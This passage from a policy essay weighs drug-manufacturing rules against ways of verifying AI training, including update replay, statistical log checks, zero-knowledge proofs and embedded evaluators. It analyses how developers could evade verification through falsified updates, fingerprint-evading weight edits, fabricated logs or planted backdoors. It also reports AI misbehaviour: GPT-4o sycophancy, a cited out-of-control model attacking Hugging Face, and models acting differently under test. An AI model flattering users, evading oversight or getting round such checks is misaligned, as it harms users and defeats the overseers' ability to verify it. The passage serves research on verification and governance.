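5. It restores the state before a selected update, runs the declared code again and compares the results.
6. When the developer releases a model, the program records a digest of all its weights and the values of a few chosen at random.

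The program decides whether to check an update only after the developer has committed to the result, so the developer can't limit its cheating to updates it knows won't be checked.

The verifier reads the finished chain without repeating any training. It checks the signatures, whether each update starts where the previous one ended, whether the replays matched, and whether the released model belongs to the chain. The update code can stay secret, because the verifier needs only its digest. The verifier can also check whether a particular passage was in the training data. An inspector could use this to confirm that the required safety examples went in and the test questions stayed out. This is better evidence than the access logs in Europe's draft rules for drug factories.

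Fingerprints make the method practical by reducing the amount of data to store. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing a copy after each of 100,000 updates would require 200,000 terabytes. The program instead multiplies each table of weights by a narrow table of random numbers and keeps a digest of the much smaller result.

Rounding differences grow over a whole training procedure, so reruns give different results even when the procedure is followed exactly. A replay covers only one update from a recorded starting point, so these differences have little time to grow.

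Liu and Sharma tested models with up to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, on two chips, recording and checking took at most 1.19 times the normal time and 1.11 times the normal memory. At that rate, a 100-day run would take up to 119 days. They have not tried the method on the thousands of chips that a frontier run uses.

### The chance of catching a false update

Suppose a developer makes *k* false updates and the program replays each update with probability *p*. If every replay of a false update exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

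1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This is the same calculation as for contaminated tablets.

| False updates | Chance of catching one, replaying 1% | Chance of catching one, replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

At the 1% replay rate, a developer has to falsify about 300 updates before the chance of catching it reaches 95%. That is only 0.3% of a run of 100,000 updates, but it may be enough to do harm. Betley and colleagues made a model broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples. A developer that secretly added 6,000 examples at 32 per update would need 188 false updates, and the program would catch it about 85% of the time. With 600 examples per update, it would need only ten false updates, and the chance of catching it would drop to 10%. The replay rate should therefore be higher for training with large batches.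 Safety training usually takes far fewer updates than pretraining, so an agreement could require the program to replay every safety training update.

The formula should hold for training on undeclared data, because such training also changes the optimiser's state, which each replay compares in full. It can fail if the developer edits the weights directly and leaves the optimiser's state alone, because a replay checks the weights only by comparing their fingerprints and then one weight chosen at random. If a developer found an edit that the fingerprint missed and that changed 1% of the weights, the chance of catching each false update would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. With 300 false updates, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 95% to 3%.

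Liu and Sharma tried to construct such edits to a model with 100 million weights, and the fingerprint detected all of them. That is encouraging, but a government could put far more effort into the attack than two researchers did.

A government could also attack the recording program, which would be easier. The replays happen on the developer's own machines, so the scheme works only if the developer can't tamper with that program. Liu and Sharma deliberately made the program's core hard to read, and they assume that nobody can copy, alter or imitate it. That may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what they built it for, but it is a weak basis for a treaty, because the state under inspection would own the computers and could spend years studying the program.

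The verifier also needs the starting and final weights, which developers guard most closely. Rival states would probably have to do this part of the check in a facility that both trust.

The single-use number is meant to prevent a developer from restarting the same dishonest run until the program happens to check only honest updates. The verifier registers each attempt, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

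### Statistical tests and mathematical proofs

A verifier might try to avoid replaying any of the training by checking whether the logs look normal. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on very small models, with at most 500,000 weights. The verifier first trains its own model by the same procedure and records statistics about the gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the weights. A second program learns what these statistics normally look like and flags runs whose statistics differ.

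The method can detect some crude tampering. If a developer reverses the sign of a randomly chosen fraction *s* of the gradient's entries, one measure of how consistently the gradient points in one direction falls to (1 − 2*s*)² of its usual value. With 30% reversed, it falls to 16%, which is easy to spot.

Nguyen and colleagues fabricated logs by stopping some training runs early and filling in the rest with statistics copied from the real part, plus a little noise. No statistical test they tried could tell these runs from genuine ones much better than chance.

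Only rerunning parts of the training exposed the fabrication. If a developer fabricates a share *s* of the run and the verifier reruns *n* randomly chosen segments, the chance of escaping detection should be at most (1 − *s*)^*n*. If one-tenth of the run is fabricated and ten segments are rerun, the limit is 35%. In the experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs escaped, depending on the type of model. Rerunning 29 segments would bring the limit below 5%. But a developer who tampered with just one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would escape detection at least 88% of the time if ten segments were rerun.

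SciCheck is too expensive to use on frontier models. It costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again, mainly because the verifier has to train a model of its own.

Zero-knowledge proofs offer much stronger assurance. They let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The proof can cover every update, and the verifier doesn't have to trust a program on the developer's machines. But the method is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grows in proportion to size, a model with 2 billion weights would need up to 200 seconds per update, or about 230 days for 100,000 updates. They also cite a proposal to use dedicated hardware to produce such proofs for frontier models, but so far it is only a sketch.

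Proofs may become practical sooner for short rounds of fine-tuning. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report that proving one update takes 17 to 31 seconds and checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. Proving 10,000 updates one after another would take two to four days. The method works only for fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The proofs also rely on approximate arithmetic, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

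### Stored weights as retained samples

Drug manufacturers keep samples of each batch so that a laboratory can test them if a problem appears later. Stored model weights serve the same purpose, and they don't degrade or get used up in testing. If researchers discovered a new kind of jailbreak, an inspector could try it on every model a developer had released in the past five years.

The inspector would have to know that the stored model is the one people use. Comparing digests proves that two files are identical, but a remote user can't see which file is answering. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running both the tests and the public service inside trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and can show which code and weights they contain. Scher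 and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Drug inspectors have a legal right to enter factories, while AI developers have mostly given outsiders access voluntarily. Early in 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning they write before answering. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

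Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive deeper, employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

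Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Critics still see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government oversight. Their concerns are reasonable, because Anthropic chose its own assessor. If METR found something serious, it could publish a report but couldn't order Anthropic to do anything, whereas the FDA can go to court.

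OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its team will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception.

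NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

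The main argument for letting assessors work inside a company is that tests of the finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which an out-of-control OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Some risks also depend on company procedures that no test of the model alone would reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place the company uses a model.

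Inspectors under an international agreement would need at least as much access as METR has at Anthropic, the same freedom to publish, and a clearer standard to inspect against. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, which would make two inspectors more likely to reach the same verdict. A government would want to audit another country's assessors before relying on them, much as PIC/S audits inspectorates.

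### Verifying a safety case under a treaty

Scher and Thiergart outline how states could combine these methods. Their scheme is built around a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue that the system isn't capable enough to cause one, that controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even though it could cause harm. In future, the developer might also rely on the judgement of AI advisers already shown to be trustworthy.

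The developer would submit this argument to an international body before training, along with its plan for the training data, the model's architecture, the tests during training, the filters on the model's output and the permitted uses. The body would approve or reject the plan, as a regulator does with a drug application.

Inspectors would then check several things:

- They would rerun parts of the training to confirm that it matched the plan.
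- They would rerun the safety tests or have the developer run them in a trusted execution environment. Experiments cited in the safety case would need a secure log, so that the developer couldn't invent them or hide the failures.
- They would make sure that the weights never left a small number of secure data centres, and that the filters were running there.
- They would look for other AI development that the state hadn't declared.

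The last of these, ruling out a second training run somewhere else, may be the hardest, because even a perfect record of one run is no evidence about another. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 high-end AI chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. A state could probably hide such a site, and could link several together for a large run. They therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres.

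They describe most of these methods as technologically immature. If states needed to verify safety cases soon, inspectors would have to compensate with much greater access, such as reading the developer's code themselves. A drug inspector would find that normal, but few AI developers would welcome inspectors from a rival country reading their code.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of the technology and describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use external devices that would monitor data passing between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

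Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress on a long list of unsolved problems. Researchers still need a way to confirm, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. They also need tests that detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Being fooled in this way is the weakness that matters most for schemes like Training Witnesses. Somebody also has to build small computing clusters that both sides trust, and enclosures that reveal tampering.

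The methods that rely on people could start much sooner, and an insider exposed Ranbaxy. But it's unclear how well these methods would work in a country where engineers could go to prison for speaking to foreign inspectors.

### Deviations and faulty procedures

Replaying updates would not reveal deviations in the declared code itself. If a mistake in that code applied a penalty to the wrong part of a model's output, a system like Training Witnesses would still certify the run, because each replay would repeat the mistake. To find it, someone would have to read the code and compare it with the approved procedure.

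In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead.

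This looks more like the valsartan case than a deviation from procedure. As far as OpenAI's account shows, the company trained the model as planned and ran the tests it had specified. An inspector working on site with a complete signed record and a replay of every update could have confirmed this, and users would still have received the same flattering model. The remedy was to change the procedure, and OpenAI said it would start treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

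Proof that a developer followed a procedure is therefore not proof that the procedure works.

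## Whether the drug model fits AI safety training: a worked specification and the arguments

One way to test how far the drug model applies to AI is to write a specification for a training procedure in the drug model's terms. Suppose a developer post-trains a base model to refuse requests for help with chemical and biological weapons while still answering ordinary science questions. The table pairs each drug concept with its counterpart in this procedure and rates how much of that counterpart exists today. The numbers in the example are invented and aren't recommendations for how much safety data or testing to use.

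| Drug concept | Counterpart in the example | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Written standard for which requests the model should refuse or answer | Available, but each company writes its own |
| Quality attributes | Share of weapons requests the model fulfils, and share of ordinary questions it refuses | Partial: measurable, but the scoring is unreliable |
| Process parameters | Training settings that affect these two rates | Partial: some evidence, mostly from small models |
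| Permitted ranges | Combinations of settings that keep both rates within limits | Missing for frontier models |
| Control strategy | Data checks, training records, tests and output filters | Partial: some pieces are only prototypes |
| Deviation handling | Recording and investigating departures from the procedure | Partial: companies follow their own rules |
| Revalidation triggers | Changes that call for new evidence, such as a new base model | Partial: some are obvious, others have no clear threshold |

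### The standard and the two error rates

Some companies already publish behaviour standards. Anthropic calls its standard a constitution, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* among the company's efforts to address the risks of AI. Rival states would probably find it easier to agree on weapons than on most other subjects, but they would still have to settle borderline cases, such as whether the model should explain to a medical student how nerve agents stop a person's breathing.

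The developer has to measure two rates, because a model that refused everything would never help build a weapon but would be useless. Suppose the specification allows the model to fulfil at most 1% of weapons requests and refuse at most 5% of ordinary questions, and the developer must show with 95% confidence that the model meets each limit.

| | Tested | Errors | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Limit |
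|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests fulfilled | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6% | 0.97% | 1% |
| Ordinary questions refused | 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 5% |

This model passes, but only just. One more fulfilled weapons request would raise the first bound to 1.03%.

The result also depends on the judge that scores the answers, which is usually another model. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of proper refusals as harmful, it would count about 32 failures instead of 12, and the tested model would fail. If it instead missed half of the harmful answers, a count of 12 would mean that the tested model had fulfilled 24 requests, or 1.2%. The developer would therefore also have to validate the judge and show that its error rate is well below the limit being tested.

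Even an accurate score applies only to this model and to requests like those in the test. The rest of the specification is meant to give some assurance about failures the tests miss.

### Finding the settings that matter

To find the process parameters, the developer would vary the training settings and see which change the two rates. Two plausible candidates are the length of training and the weight of the safety reward, meaning how much a proper refusal counts compared with a helpful answer. Suppose experiments with several runs at each setting give the following upper bounds.

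| Weight of safety reward | Normal training: weapons requests fulfilled | Normal training: ordinary questions refused | Double length: weapons requests fulfilled | Double length: ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% (fails) | 2.0% | 1.3% (fails) | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 7.0% (fails) |
| 2.0 | 0.4% | 7.6% (fails) | 0.4% | 12.0% (fails) |

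The developer could reasonably set the weight anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 at the normal training length, but 1.5 is too high at double that length. A developer that studied the weight only at normal length and then trained for longer could end up with a model that refuses too many ordinary questions.

Producing such a table for a frontier model would take many expensive runs, so the developer would fill it in with small models and assume that the ranges hold for a large one. This is risky because emergent misalignment, for instance, was worse in larger models. The developer might also overlook a setting that matters, such as answer length in Rao and colleagues' experiment.

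### Controls, deviations and changes

The control strategy spreads the checks over the whole process. Someone compares the training data with the declared list before training starts, a program records the settings and updates, and a team that had no part in the training runs the final tests with secret questions. The developer can also place a filter between the model and its users. If the model fulfils 0.6% of weapons requests and the filter blocks 90% of those answers, only 0.06% of requests succeed. But a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. If the filter blocks only half of the answers, 0.3% of requests succeed, five times as many.

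According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require part of the paperwork. Frontier developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards, which report their models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic proposes that the law also require regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator.

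Suppose a bug sets the weight of the safety reward to 2.0 for the last tenth of training. After a comparable error, a drug company would have to record the deviation, investigate it and decide whether to destroy the batch. An AI developer can do better by restoring the model it saved before the bug and repeating the last tenth correctly. If it wants to keep the faulty model, passing the usual tests shouldn't be enough, because those measure only two rates and the bug may have changed something else. Inspectors also shouldn't penalise a developer for every deviation it records, because that would give its staff a reason to stop recording them.

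A new base model is the clearest trigger for revalidation, but it isn't always obvious what counts as new. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, suggest that a model with nearly the same architecture and data as an existing one might not count as new. The experiments on repeated training suggest that it should, because a second pretraining run on the same data noticeably changed which jailbreaks worked.

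Changes outside the weights are even harder to classify. A developer can make a model more capable by connecting it to new software or giving it more computing time for each answer. The specification could require new evidence for large changes and let the developer make smaller ones under a plan agreed in advance, as FDA does for medical software. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as large, and several small changes could add up to a large one.

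### The American dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The American debate about treating AI like medicine mostly leaves out these questions. It concerns whether the government should approve each model before release, rather than rules for how developers make models.

On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which companies would release new models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The resulting order was much weaker. President Trump cancelled a stricter version in May because he thought it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

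Trump signed the final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced hacking abilities before sharing them with other trusted partners. That part of the order includes a clause that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had pushed for the clause.

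OpenAI's position has moved back and forth. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems (AI Now Institute, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024). In June 2026 he urged Congress to reject pre-release approvals and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). By September OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules, including independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). It also endorsed a plan to require outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

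The last two positions are compatible, because a law can require an evaluation without giving anyone a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little force unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to meet its deadlines.

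Two other proposals come closer to manufacturing rules. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of the main frontier developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). These audits would resemble factory inspections more than drug approvals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training as well as the release of the finished model.

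The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes government vetting because it expects regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. Its main example is from 2026, when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models and the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban impossible to enforce and shut the models down. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It dislikes FDA-style approval but considers this informal process worse, since a formal one would at least provide published reasons and a right of appeal.

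Cato's complaint about arbitrary decisions is a good argument for a written specification, because a developer that had met the published limits could point to them in court. A specification would do less to prevent regulatory capture, since companies propose their own limits under the ICH model. AI Now Institute, which supports regulation much more than Cato does, also warns that the FDA depends on fees from the companies it reviews and must account to them for its budget.

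### Products, harms and hidden work

Carpenter and Ezell analyse approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a product can go ahead. This works for drugs partly because the regulator can identify the product, measure its risks and see what the company is doing. Carpenter and Ezell argue that all three tasks are harder for AI.

A drug molecule is the same for every patient, so regulators can combine evidence from thousands of people who took it. AI models keep changing after release because customers can fine-tune them or build them into larger systems, and the evidence about the original model may then no longer apply. A manufacturing rule avoids some of this problem, since it governs what the developer does before release, and a digest identifies the finished model exactly. But the rule has no effect on what customers do afterwards, which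 is a serious gap for models whose weights anyone can download.

The harms of drugs are also better understood than those of AI. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to detect it and estimate how often it occurs. Regulators may be able to describe an AI harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

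GMP is only a partial answer, because it relies on clinical trials to measure harm to patients, and AI has no equivalent of those trials. In the worked example, nobody can say how many attacks the developer would prevent by cutting the share of weapons requests its model fulfills from 2% to 0.6%, so the developer could follow the specification perfectly and still not know whether its limits were strict enough. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle, and the example supports their view.

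Their third concern, that regulators can't see what developers do, has become somewhat less serious since they wrote in 2024. They contrasted AI companies with American banks, which report hundreds of indicators every quarter and face more than 60,000 government examiners. AI developers still receive far less scrutiny, but some now have assessors working inside the company. Large training runs also need so much computing power that data centre operators are likely to notice them. Drug regulators miss things too. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

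Carpenter and Ezell point out that American drug law started in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products, but regulators couldn't stop most drugs from reaching the market until decades later. They expect AI regulators to learn from lighter rules in a similar way, though they admit that this is a poor plan if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. They don't claim to have shown that approval regulation is impossible for AI.

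They also see reasons for and against international harmonisation. Common rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because the harms can spread across borders and developers can move to countries with laxer rules. But if every country has the same rules, nobody learns which alternatives work better. ICH's approach is a reasonable compromise because every company has to answer the same questions about its process but can do so in its own way.

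### Whether regulation can produce the science it needs

Regulators may wait a long time if they have to wait until scientists can measure the risks of AI. AI Now argues that drug regulation helped create the knowledge it relied on. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. Supporters of mandatory AI audits make the same point about aviation and nuclear power, which also lacked a mature safety science when governments began to regulate them.

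Carpenter and Ezell give the regulator less credit. They say drug rules developed along with pharmacology, statistics and cancer research, and that much of this progress happened outside FDA. The two accounts are compatible. A government can make companies collect evidence, but it can't guarantee that anyone will know how to interpret it. For example, a law could require developers to prove that their models don't behave better when they recognise a test, but that wouldn't give developers a reliable way to prove it.

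The low uptake of design spaces suggests that companies do few studies beyond those required. An AI agreement that relied on similar rewards would probably get little extra research from developers, so the studies would have to be compulsory.

AI Now thinks that FDA's methods work best for finished applications with a definite purpose, such as a tool that reads scans, and don't fit every stage of AI development. To apply them to the general-purpose models underneath, regulators would have to foresee every possible harm, which may be impossible. AI Now suggests that for these models, regulators could learn more from how governments handle systemic risk in finance. It still thinks that FDA-style documentation would be a big improvement on current practice. It also wants regulators to check whether AI products work, as FDA does with drugs, so that they can weigh the benefits against the risks.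 In the worked example, the limit on refusing ordinary questions is a small check of this kind.

### Regulating the company

A government that can't measure the final risk can still require companies to manage it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called this management-based regulation in a 2003 article. Each firm has to analyse its own risks, plan its own controls and document them. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries where firms differ too much for one prescribed method and results are too hard to measure for regulators to set a simple target. AI training meets both conditions, and GMP already works largely this way. The main danger is that a company can conceal bad controls with good documents, as Ranbaxy did, so inspectors also need evidence that the company didn't write.

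In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the developer as a whole. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They prefer this to model-based thresholds because those go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

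Rules about individual models also miss some dangers. A spy could steal a training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might own one highly capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker one that does, and the two could be dangerous together. The worked specification covers only one training procedure, so it wouldn't address any of these dangers.

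Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast medicines with banking. Drug rules apply to one product at a time, they argue, and a medicine that has left the factory can't usually become riskier because of something the company does later, whereas a bank's mistake can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. This describes drug approval well but manufacturing less well. A factory keeps producing new batches, and a change there can make a safe medicine dangerous, as happened with valsartan. Inspectors therefore examine how the company trains its staff, checks its suppliers and handles deviations. In that respect GMP is already quite close to bank supervision, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI developers as companies fits the manufacturing half of drug regulation better than they suggest.

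A spending threshold would be harder to apply between rival states, because a government could divide a project among several organisations or leave a military laboratory out of the accounts.

### What to standardise, and who should do it

Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, argue that international standards bodies such as ISO should not try to standardise the newest AI techniques. An ISO standard takes between 18 months and three years to write, and developers update their models so often that a certificate may lose its value soon after the company receives it. Some interviewees also worried about who writes the standards. A few large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once, while others, including OpenAI, are largely absent.

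Roberts and Ziosi recommend that these bodies write general standards for processes and management, and leave detailed technical specifications to government AI institutes and industry groups, which can work faster. Their case study was fairness in language models, where countries disagree about the goal itself. One interviewee noted that a common American test for discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. States would probably agree more easily that a model shouldn't help people make nerve gas, but the delays would affect any subject. The ICH guidelines also take years and contain few numbers, which suggests the same division of labour.

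In the worked example, an agreement would then fix only the general duties: developers would have to set limits for both error rates, find out which settings affect them and investigate deviations. Those duties could stay the same for years. The test questions, the judge and the permitted ranges might need revision for every new generation of models, so the institutes and developers would have to update them through a quicker procedure.

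Government AI institutes have started to agree on some of the technical detail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a network with nine other members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not among them, although it takes part in ICH. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice guidance, which is for outside organisations that evaluate AI models. It covers how to:

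- define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable benchmarks
- keep the model's settings and the scoring criteria comparable between evaluations
- bring out the model's full abilities, so that a weak result doesn't just reflect a clumsy test
- keep logs and find errors in the evaluation itself

Although all of this concerns testing rather than training, it would still help with the quality attributes in the example, where two evaluators using different judges could report failure rates of 0.6% and 1.6% for the same model.

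Canada's institute also favours openness about the aims and methods of evaluations, but would let evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. Withholding these would make it harder for a developer to cheat the test in the way somebody cheated the test for heparin.

Some supporters of international AI standards want countries to recognise one another's safety certificates, as they do in aviation. Each country could then adopt compatible rules at its own pace. Shared evaluation methods would make this easier, but recognition would save less work for evaluations than it does for factory inspections. A government that doubts a foreign test result can repeat the test on the same model if the developer gives it access, but it can't observe a training run that has already ended. Mutual recognition would therefore be most useful for inspections of training, which the network's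 guidance doesn't cover.
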